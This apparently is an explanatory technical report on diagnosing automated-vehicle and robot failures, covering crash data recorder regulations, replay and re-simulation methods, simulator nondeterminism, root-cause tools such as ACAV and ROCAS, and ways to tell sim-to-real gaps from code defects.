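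A continuous recorder runs without needing a trigger. The Chinese standard requires this type in buses and heavier trucks and lets makers of passenger cars and light vans choose between it and a triggered recorder, according to extracts from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024). The consultation draft, given in full in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Intelligent and connected vehicle*, called for at least eight hours of continuous data. If the final text keeps that figure, the recorder may already have overwritten the relevant data when a company hears about a school bus violation the next day.

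Crashes can also destroy the recording. Under the Chinese draft, if an impact cuts the normal power supply, the recorder must still save the data from before the impact but need not save the data from after it. The draft also lets the recorder save incomplete data when the ADS and the vehicle fail severely, which is when an investigator would most want complete data. In February 2026 the UN group had still not agreed on fire-resistant storage, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

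### What the rules for road vehicles preserve

The event data recorder is the oldest of the required devices and the least useful for this purpose. It stores data such as speed, braking and seat belt use for a few seconds around a crash. In the US, the federal rule originally set the pre-crash recording at five seconds, and a December 2024 amendment lengthens that to 20 seconds for future vehicles. A longer record would show more clearly that a car failed to brake, but not whether its software had detected anything to brake for.

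Regulation 160 also leaves out location data. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) summarizes a proposed amendment that would adapt the regulation to vehicles that an ADS can drive, but still exclude the date and time of the event. That protects privacy, but without a time, investigators will have more trouble aligning the recorder's data with other logs.

Automated driving brought a second kind of recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, requires one in cars that can keep their lane on a highway without constant supervision. The DSSAD records events such as the system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, starting an emergency maneuver or having a severe failure. Each entry has a date, a time to the second and, where appropriate, a reason. The software version must also be identifiable. But the regulation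 doesn't require pictures or a list of detected objects, so the record mainly shows whether the driver or the system was in control.

*IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021) described the task of the UN group behind these rules as recording data that could "establish the cause of any crash", as well as the status of the system and the driver. The UN working party on automated vehicles later narrowed the aim. According to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs, the primary objective became monitoring overall safety performance and identifying when the ADS was in control. Other uses, including determining liability, were allowed but secondary.

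Records of control have some diagnostic value. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, points out that they let investigators check whether the system followed the correct procedure, for example when it had to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. If the log shows a severe failure and no attempt to stop, something went wrong in the fallback. But if the automated driving system (ADS) drove into an object without reacting to it, the log may contain only the collision.

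Newer UN rules require considerably more. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on June 24, 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Their requirements include a data recorder (UN News, 2026). The rules are not yet in force as a binding UN regulation. The UN sent draft Regulation 185 to governments on July 30 (United Nations, 2026), and it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object.

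GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes the recorder that the UN group had in mind. The recorder stores time-stamped events, as under Regulation 157, and a continuous series of measurements around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group had agreed to a correction to the draft that made pictures mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. "Sensor information" could mean the camera's original picture or the processed version that a network received. In the cup case, only the processed version, or at least its number, would have identified the stale buffer.

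China's standard, GB 44497-2024, has applied to new vehicle models seeking approval since January 1, 2026. The detailed tables come from the consultation draft, so some numbers may have changed in the final version. For each crash or near miss in a vehicle without continuous recording, the draft required data from 15 seconds before the event to 5 seconds after it, or less if the ADS switched on later or off earlier. The recorder had to save:

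- the type, position and relative speed of the objects that the ADS detected, ten times a second
- pictures or video of the surroundings, four times a second
- the steering and the speed or acceleration that the ADS requested, four times a second
- the vehicle's actual speed, ten times a second, and its acceleration, 50 times a second

Saved images, the list of detected objects and the braking requests from the automated driving system (ADS) could help an investigator narrow down where a failure began. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who is plainly visible in the images. If the pedestrian is missing from the list of detected objects, the fault is in perception or an earlier stage. If the pedestrian is on the list but the ADS requested no braking, the likely source is prediction or planning. If the ADS requested braking and the car did not slow down, the brakes or their control software need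 to be checked.

Knowing which stage failed doesn't establish whether the cause was a software bug or learned misbehavior. A pedestrian could be missing from the list because the network's training included nobody in such clothing, or because a program dropped the image before it reached the network. The draft doesn't require the network's exact input to be recorded, so the data it does require can't distinguish these two causes. It requires the version of the recorder's software but not of the driving software, and its tables have no entries for calibration, random seeds or remote assistance. The manufacturer's own files may contain some of this information. Another Chinese standard, GB 44496-2024, covers software updates, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), and could help investigators work out which version a car was running.

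Some smaller choices in the draft would also lose information. The recorder stores only the most probable type for each object, so if a network assigned a 51% probability to a plastic bag and 49% to a child, the record would show only a bag. The draft requires space for only nine objects and gives no rule for choosing them at a crowded crossing, so a pedestrian missing from the record may have been detected by the ADS but left out for lack of space. With pictures taken four times a second, a car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 meters between them. If a second collision happens while the recorder is still saving the first, the draft requires only the time of the second to be recorded.

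Suppliers have objected to the cost of such rules. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns that "excessive or non-essential data retention" would raise cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle designs. That worry is reasonable for the 5.4 terabytes an hour calculated earlier, but much weaker for short recordings. The Chinese draft allows a single forward camera with 900,000 pixels, so 20 seconds of uncompressed pictures take up 900,000 × 3 × 4 × 20 = 216 million bytes. The five events that the draft requires a car to store would need about 1.1 gigabytes, which fits on a very cheap memory card.

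Investigators should therefore be able to narrow down the stage at which a failure began using data recorded under Regulation 185 or the Chinese standard, but mostly not with data from Regulation 157 or ordinary event data recorders. None of these guarantees enough data to tell a code defect, a sim-to-real gap and a generalization failure apart. The engineering body IEEE also has a standard for automated-driving recorders, IEEE 1616.1, but it is voluntary (IEEE, 2023). The UN rules could still change. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, seven members, including China, the EU and the US, asked in November 2026 for authority to prepare amendments to Regulation 185, with the first drafts due by January 2028.

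### Robots off the road

The EU's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) will apply to factory and warehouse robots from January 20, 2027. It has two logging requirements relevant to finding the cause of a failure. Control systems must log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on the market, and keep this log for five years after each upload. If a machine has self-evolving behavior and some autonomy, it must also record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep that data for a year.

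From the version log, an investigator could learn whether and when the software changed before an accident, which the Chinese draft's crash record would not show. The second duty is much vaguer, because the regulation doesn't specify which signals to record or how often. This duty also covers only software that performs a safety function. If a learned policy controls a robot arm that picks up cups, and a separate system stops the arm whenever a person comes near, the duty applies only to the separate system, so a failed grasp need not be recorded.

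Alan Winfield, a roboticist, and Marina Jirotka, a researcher in responsible computing, made the best-known proposal for robots in general. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), they argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, continuously storing sensor data and relevant internal states. They called it ethical because they thought nobody could hold a robot's makers and operators to account without its record.

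The ethical black box has had some influence, but no major regulator has made it compulsory. Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues built prototypes for research robots, staged mock accidents to test the investigation process, and published a draft open standard for social robots in 2022. The same year, IEEE published IEEE 7001, a transparency standard that Winfield helped to write. It grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, including accident investigators, so a buyer could use it to specify how much a robot must record. Compliance with the standard is voluntary.

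To explain the cup case, an ethical black box would have to record more than sensor readings and decisions. From the camera's pictures and the policy's chosen steps, an investigator could tell that the arm reached for the wrong place while the cup was in the camera's view, but not why. The stale buffer sits between the camera and the policy, so the box would also have to record the buffer's output.

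## Can the failure be replayed?

In the cup case, an engineer could run the network again on the saved picture. This is a simple form of open-loop replay, which feeds recorded inputs to the software and compares its outputs with the recorded ones, but doesn't let those outputs affect what happens next. Closed-loop re-simulation rebuilds the scene in a simulator, so the software's actions change what it sees next. Open-loop replay helps explain why the software did what it did, while closed-loop re-simulation is better for estimating whether different software would have avoided the failure. Both are harder when the same software can behave differently on the same inputs.

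### Open-loop replay

Suppose a driverless car has hit a parked van. An open-loop replay would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers load the code, network weights and settings that the car was using at the time.
2. They start the replay several seconds before the failure, because many programs remember earlier inputs. A program that tracks a pedestrian, for example, combines the latest picture with where the pedestrian was before.
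3. They feed in the recorded data in the original order and with the original timing.
4. They compare each output with the one in the recording.
5. They change one suspected cause, such as a calibration file, and repeat the replay.

If the outputs match in step 4, the recorded inputs and the software are enough to explain what the car decided. If they don't match, the replay is missing something that affected the car, such as a late message, a random choice or a fault in the computer. A match doesn't separate a code defect from a generalization failure, since both will repeat. But it does let engineers study the failure away from the car and inspect every intermediate result.

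Replay can also begin partway along the chain. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) replayed only the planner of Apollo, Baidu's open-source automated driving system (ADS). Apollo's modules send one another messages, and the planner uses the latest message it has received of each kind. The recordings contained the messages but not which of them the planner had used for each plan, so the team had to infer it. They reasoned that the planner couldn't have used a message sent after the plan, was more likely to have used a newer message than an older one, and wouldn't go back to an old message after using a newer one.

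With this inference, the replayed planner produced exactly the original path for 224,888 of 231,463 plans (97%). When the team reran the whole scenarios in a simulator instead, an average of only 1,116 plans (0.5%) matched exactly.

The scenarios included 658 collisions. Replaying the planner reproduced the faulty plan behind every collision, whereas only 471 of the collisions happened again in all nine full reruns. The comparison slightly favors replay, because a full rerun had to reproduce the collision itself and not just the plan. Replay also took the positions and predicted movements of other road users as given. If perception had missed a pedestrian, the planner would have repeated a plan that was reasonable for an empty road.

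### When the new software would have acted differently

Open-loop replay is misleading when engineers use it to test a fix. Suppose the car was traveling at 10 m/s, the van was 30 meters ahead, and the car never braked. The engineers write a new version that brakes immediately at 5 m/s² and run it on the old recording.

| Time | Situation in the recording | Situation if the new version had been driving |
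|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m from the van, 10 m/s | 30 m from the van, 10 m/s |
| 1 s | 20 m from the van, 10 m/s | 22.5 m from the van, 5 m/s |
| 2 s | 10 m from the van, 10 m/s | 20 m from the van, stopped |
| 3 s | Collision | 20 m from the van, stopped |

The output at 0 seconds is informative because the new version requests braking where the old one did not. After that, the pictures still show the van approaching at full speed. At 2 seconds the new version may request an emergency swerve, but only because the replay has put it in a situation it would have avoided. The replay also can't show whether the car would have stopped in time or been hit from behind.

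Engineers should therefore trust the comparison only up to the first output that would have moved the machine noticeably differently. If the two versions differ by a tiny steering correction, the recording may remain a fair approximation for another second or so, but if only one of them makes a hard stop, the recording becomes useless almost immediately.

### Closed-loop re-simulation

Engineers have to rebuild the scene to find out what would have happened next. They convert the recorded positions of the car and other road users into the simulator's coordinates, then add the map, the weather and the traffic lights. The simulator generates camera images or other sensor data, the software responds by steering and braking, and the simulator moves the car and generates the next set of data.

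Engineers should first run the original software in the rebuilt scene. If the crash doesn't recur, the scene may lack whatever caused it, so a new version's success there is weak evidence that the fix works. If the crash does recur, they can change one thing and run the scene again.

Other road users are hard to replay. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes a counterfactual simulation in which the other vehicle follows a predetermined path. This keeps the test controlled, but in the van example, a car following behind on a fixed path might hit the newly stopped car, even though a human driver would have braked. Engineers can make the simulated drivers react, but then they are guessing how the actual drivers would have behaved.

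Simulated images can also make a replay misleading. If the network mistook a real reflection for open road, and the simulator doesn't draw that reflection, the network may drive perfectly in the rebuilt scene. The network could still be at fault, because the replay simulator may omit the same kind of reflection as the simulator used for training.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

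In one of Huai and colleagues' scenarios, a parked car blocks Apollo's lane while another car waits at a red light. The same version of Apollo drove this scenario 20 times. In 16 runs, it stopped well behind the waiting car. In others, it pulled alongside that car, turned left from a straight-only lane, and hit it.

Huai and colleagues found that the planner gave the same plan whenever it received the same input, but the input depended on when messages arrived. If a message about the car's position arrives a few milliseconds late, the planner uses the previous one. The resulting path is slightly different, so the car moves to a slightly different place, and every later input changes too.

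Similar variation can arise inside a program. Many programs run several threads, sequences of instructions that a computer carries out at the same time. If one thread writes a new position while another reads it, the result depends on which finishes first, and that can change with the computer's workload.

Arithmetic can also make a replay differ from the original run, because computers round their results and the order of additions can affect the rounding. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but they still round. Graphics processors split a neural network's sums into parallel pieces, and some programs add up the pieces in whatever order they finish, so the total can vary slightly between runs. The difference is usually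 harmless, but it can push a score of 0.4999999 over a threshold of 0.5.

Some policies are random by design. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) tested a robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's vision-language-action model (VLA). The model turns random noise into an action that suits the picture and the instruction. Fixing the random seed removes this source of variation, but not the others.

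A simulator may not replay a failure the same way each time, partly because simulators built on video game software often do several jobs at once to draw images faster. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin also warn about simulators that schedule events by the real clock instead of simulated time. If one computer needs 10 seconds to simulate a second of driving and another needs 2, the same event can happen at different points in the drive.

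Engineers can reduce the variation by making the simulator and the software take turns in fixed steps, but this can also remove the failure they are looking for. A crash that depended on a late message won't recur in a replay where every message is on time, so they also have to test with the original timing.

### How much simulators vary

CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator, has long had this problem. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that road users in repeated CARLA runs strayed by up to 59 cm from their average path. The study's tolerance was 1 cm, which CARLA met only when the computer was at no more than 75% of its capacity and the run ended at the first collision.

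Later studies counted flaky tests, whose results change between runs although nobody has changed the test or the software. The rates vary enormously:

- *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failed test. The researchers discarded these cases from their dataset.
- Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found much more. According to Valle and colleagues, the share reached 68% by one definition of flakiness and 74% by another in the worst setups.
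- Osikowicz and colleagues ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each, using a learned driving system. In 96 of them (43.6%), the number of traffic violations or collisions changed between runs. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, this happened in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

The 43.6% figure includes scenarios in which the car hit one vehicle in some runs and two in others, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of all crashes vanish on replay. The comparison between simulators is also imperfect, because Osikowicz and colleagues used different scenarios and driving systems in each. Still, collisions with other vehicles, which are some of the results that matter most to an investigator, were among the least repeatable violations in CARLA.

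In 217 of the study's 220 CARLA scenarios, repeated runs had already diverged within the simulator's first three observations, so most of the divergence seems to come from setting up the scene. In one scenario, a neighboring car sometimes cut in ahead of the test car and caused a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind and caused a milder one. An engineer who saw only one run of each software version could easily credit the new version with a milder crash that was due to the neighboring car.

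### How many replays are enough?

If a failure recurs in a fraction p of replays, and the replays are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replays is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that recurs in 5% of replays, a 95% chance of seeing it requires 0.95ⁿ to be 0.05 or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

So 59 replays are necessary. Ten would reveal the failure only 40% of the time, which means Osikowicz and colleagues' ten runs per scenario probably missed some of the rarer variations. A failure that recurs in 1% of replays requires 299.

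The same arithmetic applies to testing a fix. If engineers change the software and then see no failures in 20 runs, the change may have had no effect, because software that still fails 5% of the time would pass all 20 runs 36% of the time. Even 59 clean runs only make a failure rate of 5% or more unlikely, and don't show that the failure is gone.

Replays can also be slow. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that its CARLA scenarios took about 13 minutes each on average. At that speed, 59 runs take nearly 13 hours on one computer, and 299 take almost three days.

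Engineers can save time by shortening the test. Valle and colleagues adapted delta debugging, a method that repeatedly removes part of a failing test and keeps the shorter version if it still fails. In their example, a small rover that has to follow a circuit leaves it at the 17th of 20 recorded points. The method drops everything after the failure, then starts the rover halfway along, at the ninth point, and checks whether it still leaves the circuit. The method keeps shortening the test until it covers only points 14 to 17.

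Because the outcomes varied, Valle and colleagues normally repeated a run 30 times before deciding whether the failure still occurred. They also grouped the failures by type, since the same test could fail in several ways. The shortened tests often reproduced the original failure more reliably than the full ones. With the team's improved method, the median reproduction rate was 100% on two of the rover's three circuits and above 80% on the third.

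This is probably because a shorter run leaves less time for unrelated variations to build up. But a short run could mislead an investigator if the build-up itself causes the failure. For example, a buffer that falls a little further behind every minute would work properly in a ten-second test.

### Component swapping and release search

Once a failure recurs reliably enough, engineers can look for the part responsible by replacing one component at a time. They might replace the output of a perception network with the true positions of all the objects. If the car then drives correctly, the fault is in perception or an earlier stage. They might also put last month's planner into this month's software.

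A release search applies the same idea to the software's history. Suppose a car handled a scene correctly 64 releases ago and fails now. Engineers test the middle release, then search the earlier half if it fails or the later half if it works. Each test halves the range, so six tests will find the release that introduced the failure, provided that every later release also fails.

Nondeterminism makes a binary search through releases much slower. If a faulty release fails in only 5% of runs and each release gets up to 59 runs, testing six releases could take 354 runs, or 77 hours at 13 minutes each. Each faulty release would still have a nearly 5% chance of passing every run, which would send the search into the wrong half. If all six tested releases were faulty, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about a quarter.

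Even a perfect search finds a change and not necessarily a cause. Companies may ship new code and new network weights in the same release, in which case the search only shows that something in the package matters. Engineers who have the parts can test the mixed combinations:

| Code | Weights | If the new code is at fault | If the new weights are at fault | If they fail only together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
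| Old | Old | Works | Works | Works |
| New | Old | Fails | Works | Works |
| Old | New | Works | Fails | Works |
| New | New | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The mixed combinations may not be fair tests. If the new network expects a different camera or order of inputs, running it with the old code creates a new defect, much like the mismatched statistics in Tai's experiment. Even if the new weights are at fault, a bug in the training code could be the cause.

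A release can also expose an existing weakness. Suppose an update lets a car use narrower streets, where an unchanged network fails to detect open car doors. The search would correctly identify the update, and reversing it would stop the failures, but the network would still be unable to detect the doors.

There is little published evidence on how well release searches work for robots. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It describes an AI agent that looked for recent code changes that could explain failures of Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The agent proposed a code change as the cause of only one of 12 incidents, and that explanation was wrong. But it only read the code's history and didn't run the older releases, so the result doesn't show how well a release search would work.

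### ACAV and ROCAS

Two methods from 2024 automate parts of this work, each with a different meaning of "cause". ACAV analyzes the recording without rerunning the software, and ROCAS re-simulates the accident and experiments with it.

| | ACAV | ROCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Recorded messages between the modules of an ADS | Recorded positions and messages, a map, a simulator and the ADS itself |
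| Method | Compare predictions and plans with what happened next | Change the scene, then the settings, until the accident disappears |
| Test systems | Apollo 7.0 | Apollo 7.0 and LAV, a research system |
| Accidents | 110 simulated, plus 1,206 with deliberately inserted faults | 144 simulated, of 12 types |
| Success | An event found in 103 of 110; correct in 1,064 of the 1,206 | An object found for all 12 types and a setting for 10 |
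| Meaning of "cause" | One of five kinds of error during the drive | An object and a setting whose changes each prevent the accident |

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) first divides a recording into 0.08-second frames and discards parts that seem irrelevant, such as stretches with no other road users nearby. It checks the rest against rules drawn from California's driver handbook and traffic laws, for instance that a car shouldn't overtake at a junction. For each suspicious frame, it then compares where the car predicted other road users would go with where they went, as shown later in the recording.

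ACAV works through the possible errors in a fixed order. If the software had set the car to ignore the vehicle it hit, ACAV reports a wrong priority. If the software had predicted a different path for that vehicle, the prediction was wrong. If both were right, ACAV checks the decision to yield or overtake, then the planned speed. If the plan was safe but the car didn't follow it, the car was out of control, for example because it skidded.

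Sun and colleagues checked the reported events by hand, but the figure of 103 out of 110 is less impressive than it looks. ACAV reported an out-of-control vehicle in all 103 accidents because they all took place in simulated rain or snow, so that finding doesn't help much in telling the accidents apart.

The test with inserted faults is more convincing because the team knew the right answer. It changed Apollo's code in eight ways, one of which made the car ignore every road user it detected. ACAV identified the right kind of error in 96% of the accidents caused by faults in prediction and 86% of those caused by faults in planning. The faults were artificial code defects, as the team acknowledges. A learned predictor that had never seen a mobility scooter could produce the same "wrong trajectory prediction", so ACAV can help find the failing stage but can't distinguish a bug from poor training.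 None of its five kinds of error covers a road user that perception missed altogether.

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, define a root cause as a triggering object together with a "misconfiguration", meaning a badly chosen setting. Their method has four steps:

1. Re-simulate the accident from the recorded positions.
2. Search for the smallest change to the scene that prevents it, such as moving a truck slightly. The search favors objects that are close to the car and in front of it.
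3. Compare the messages from the accident with those from the accident-free run, and find the module whose messages diverged first.
4. Search for the smallest change to that module's settings that prevents the accident in the original scene. The car must behave much as before until shortly before the accident, since otherwise the search could "solve" every crash by never letting the car move.

The third step, narrowing the search to one module, matters because Apollo has 1,114 settings. It removed about 86% of them from the search on average, and without it the search found nothing in 12 hours.

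In one type of accident, Apollo hits a sedan moving at 0.98 m/s. Apollo treats anything slower than 0.99 m/s as stationary. Speeding the sedan up to 1.2 m/s prevents the collision, and so does lowering the threshold to 0.5 m/s. This diagnosis is convincing, and an engineer could act on it immediately, but the threshold isn't clearly a code defect because it is set to the value the developers chose. If that value was a poor choice, the problem is a functional insufficiency.

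ROCAS found no setting for 7 of the 144 accidents, which were of two types. In one, other vehicles hit the car from the side or behind. In the other, the car had no route to its destination and went off the road. Feng and colleagues attribute both types to missing features, which changing the settings could not add.

### What ROCAS would miss in a learned policy

LAV uses a neural network to estimate from a camera image how likely it is that the car should brake, and the car brakes if the estimate exceeds 0.1. In one case, a red truck ahead in a roundabout looked a little like a red traffic light, so the estimate rose to about 0.2 and the car came to a complete stop. ROCAS found that either removing the truck or raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop, so it reported the threshold as the misconfiguration.

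That result passes the counterfactual test, but the network had still partly mistaken a truck for a traffic light. The truck was a triggering condition, and the network's error was a performance insufficiency, quite possibly a generalization failure. Raising the threshold does not correct this error, and it makes the car less responsive to real red lights that produce a weak signal. This problem is worse in another type of accident, where LAV obeyed a traffic light meant for a different road. ROCAS raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 in that case, so the car would brake on this signal only when the network's confidence was very high.

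To check for side effects, Feng and colleagues made 200 slightly altered versions of the original drives. The car completed more of them with each new setting than with the old one. But small variations on a drive with a misleading truck may not include many faint red lights that the car should obey.

ROCAS focuses on settings because it can change them one by one and they have names that engineers understand. A network's weights have neither advantage. There can be millions or billions of them, and a small change that prevents one accident may alter the response to many other pictures. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that in an end-to-end system, ROCAS can find the triggering object but not the responsible module or setting. If a VLA drops a glass cup, ROCAS might establish that the glass mattered, but not whether training lacked glass cups, the simulator drew them badly, or a program had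 damaged the pictures.

### Newer methods from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work extends the search for triggers to learned planners. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) describes removing one object at a time from a CARLA scene and measuring how the driving changes. The car uses PlanT 2.0, a neural network that plans from a list of objects. This method shows which objects influenced the network, which is useful when there is no written rule to inspect, but it doesn't show why the network responded as it did.

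Removing objects one at a time, like correcting faults one at a time, fails when either of two objects alone would have made the car stop. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) avoids this by starting with an empty scene and adding objects one at a time. In its example, two objects at an intersection each force the car to stop, and the method detects both. However, it would miss objects that matter only in combination. In one of ROCAS's accident types, for example, a car does not pass between two stopped vehicles, though either vehicle alone might have left it plenty of room.

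*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) addresses both problems by looking for conditions that are enough to produce the failure and conditions it cannot happen without. It also uses the necessary conditions to construct a similar run in which the system succeeds. The researchers allowed each method 100 to 400 simulation runs per search. At 13 minutes a run, 400 runs would take about 87 hours.

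Seegers and colleagues diagnose failures in Volvo's mining trucks from recordings, without replaying them. Each incident produces several gigabytes of recordings and a short report from somebody on the site. Ordinary programs first pick out the relevant signals. Several AI agents then independently analyze those signals together with the code, and an explanation ranks higher if more than one agent reaches it. If the report includes a theory about the cause, only one agent receives it, so that a wrong guess doesn't bias the others.

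The system named a file that the eventual fix had changed in 10 of 12 past incidents, while a single agent with the same tools did so in 8. The system's median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. The system was better at finding the file than at explaining the failure. Of two Volvo engineers who knew the fixes, one accepted an explanation in 9 incidents and the other in 4. In 3 incidents, the system found the right file or module, but neither engineer accepted its account of what went wrong.

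All 12 incidents had a known fix in the trucks' software, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would recognize a badly trained network. It does include a good example of a defect in ordinary code that looked like one. A truck was supposed to stop at the edge of a ramp that stood for a dangerous drop, but in some repeated runs it drove onto the ramp. The software looked for impassable ground only below a certain speed, so when the truck went slightly too fast, the search switched off and the truck no longer detected the edge. The person who reported the failure had noticed the truck briefly exceeding its speed limit and blamed the speed control. The single agent followed that theory and missed the defect. The group of agents found it but ranked it third.

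## How is a simulation gap told apart from a code defect?

A policy that works in simulation can fail on the real robot because the simulator is inaccurate or because software that only the real robot uses has a defect. Engineers can tell the two apart by comparing how the simulated and real robots respond to identical commands, and by letting the robot's own software control a simulated body. If the policy fails with the robot's software but succeeds with the training software in the same simulator, the fault is in the robot's software, because the physics is the same in both runs.

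### Five kinds of gap

The Shanghai team gives a symptom, a diagnostic and a remedy for gaps in dynamics, observation, objective and distribution. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) treats actuation, meaning the motors and their low-level control, as a separate category. This helps because motor delays and hidden filters are easy to mistake for bugs. The table combines the two schemes.

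| Gap | Typical symptom | Diagnostic | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics, such as mass, friction and contact | Unexpected slipping or jamming | Send the same commands to both robots and compare the motion | Measure the parameters or add the missing mechanism |
| Sensing | A correct plan carried out in the wrong place, or failures with certain lighting or materials | Compare sensor readings from matching positions | Recalibrate, or simulate the sensor's noise and errors |
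| Actuation and delay | Overshoot, or sluggish and jerky motion | Compare commanded and measured motion at several speeds | Model the motors and the delay, then retrain |
| Success criteria | Attempts that count as successes in simulation but fail in reality | Check the criterion against physical outcomes | Redefine success, relabel the data and retrain |
| Distribution of situations | Failures concentrated on objects, layouts or starting positions missing from training | Compare success rates condition by condition | Collect or simulate the missing situations |

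A success criterion can be wrong even when the simulated physics is perfect. In one of the Shanghai team's examples, the simulator counts an insertion as successful because the part reached the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

One robot can have several of these problems at once. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) lists four differences for a small arm that moves chess pieces. The real cameras had fisheye lenses, while the simulated ones had no lens distortion. The simulator applied each new joint target as a sudden step, while the real controller moved smoothly between targets. The zero position of each real joint differed from the simulated one by a constant amount. The recordings ran at 15 to 23 frames per second but were labeled as 30, so a motion filmed at 15 looked twice as fast as it was.

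The lens and the smoothing are ordinary simulation gaps. The frame rate is a wrong value in a data file, which makes it a code defect. The joint zeros did no harm because normalizing with the real robot's statistics canceled them out, but loading the simulator's statistics by mistake would bring the error back.

### Sending the same actions to both robots

In a same-action comparison, engineers record the joint commands that the real robot received, send them to the simulated robot from the same starting position, and compare the two motions. The policy doesn't run, so its decisions can't affect the result. Aljalbout and colleagues define the error as the average squared difference between the two:

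E = (1/T) × Σ ‖s_sim(t) − s_real(t)‖²

T is the number of time steps, and s is the robot's state, such as its joint angles. Suppose an arm's elbow turns at a steady 2 rad/s and commands take 40 ms longer to act on the real arm than in the simulator. The real elbow trails the simulated one by 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 rad, or about 4.6 degrees, so E is 0.08² = 0.0064 rad². If the forearm is 50 cm long, the hand is about 4 cm behind, which is enough to miss a cup.

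A single value of E doesn't identify the cause. An elbow whose zero position is off by 0.08 rad would give the same 0.0064. As in the cup example, engineers have to look at how the error changes with the motion:

| Elbow motion | Simulated minus real angle with a 40 ms delay | Simulated minus real angle with a wrong zero |
|---|---|---|
| Forward at 2 rad/s | +0.08 rad | +0.08 rad |
| Forward at 1 rad/s | +0.04 rad | +0.08 rad |
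| Backward at 2 rad/s | −0.08 rad | +0.08 rad |
| At rest | 0 | +0.08 rad |

The clocks that timestamp the commands and the joint angles need to be synchronized, because a 40 ms difference between them would look like a delay in the logs.

Moving a joint back and forth at different frequencies separates more causes. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) did this with a robot leg's motor. Damping mainly changed the size of the response at low frequencies, and inertia changed it at high ones. Delay shifted the timing by a larger fraction of a cycle as the frequency rose, and the fitted delay was 3 ms. The 40 ms delay in the example would shift a motion that repeats once a second by 4% of a cycle, and one that repeats five times a second by 20%.

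When the real motion departs from the simulated one also matters. *A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline for Training and Deployment of Chunk-Based VLA Manipulation* (2026) describes 200 simulated cube-pushing motions repeated on a real Franka arm. The hand stayed within 1 cm of the simulated path on average, and the largest deviations came while it was touching the cube. That suggests the simulator has the wrong cube mass or table friction, although the deviation also includes the real controller's tracking errors.

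A code defect can produce a distinctive error, such as a rotation of about 90 degrees. Friction and delay seldom produce such a round number. *Making two action heads agree* (2026) describes two programs that expressed the orientation of a robot's hand in frames 90 degrees apart. Their hand positions agreed to within 0.3 mm, but the orientation errors stayed between 87 and 99 degrees. After the researchers corrected the convention and retrained, the orientation error fell to 6.7 degrees.

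The results in *FactoryBench* (2026) look similar. Across 1,155 pairs of real and simulated runs of a UR3 arm, the median error was 2.8 degrees in the joints and 13 mm in the hand's position, but about 149 degrees (2,605 milliradians) in the hand's rotation. Six joints each off by 2.8 degrees can turn the hand by at most about 17 degrees, so a mismatch in how the simulator and the robot represent rotation is a much more likely explanation than inaccurate physics in the simulator.

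Same-action comparisons work poorly on walking robots. A foot that lands a millimeter early can change the next step, and after a few seconds the real and simulated robots may be moving quite differently even if the simulator is good. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, avoid this problem by ignoring the order of the measurements. They let the policy control both robots, collect each joint's angles from each robot, sort each set from smallest to largest, and compare the sorted lists. If the real knee passed through 10, 20 and 30 degrees and the simulated knee through 32, 12 and 22, the sorted values differ by 2 degrees each. They do the same for joint speeds and for the policy's actions.

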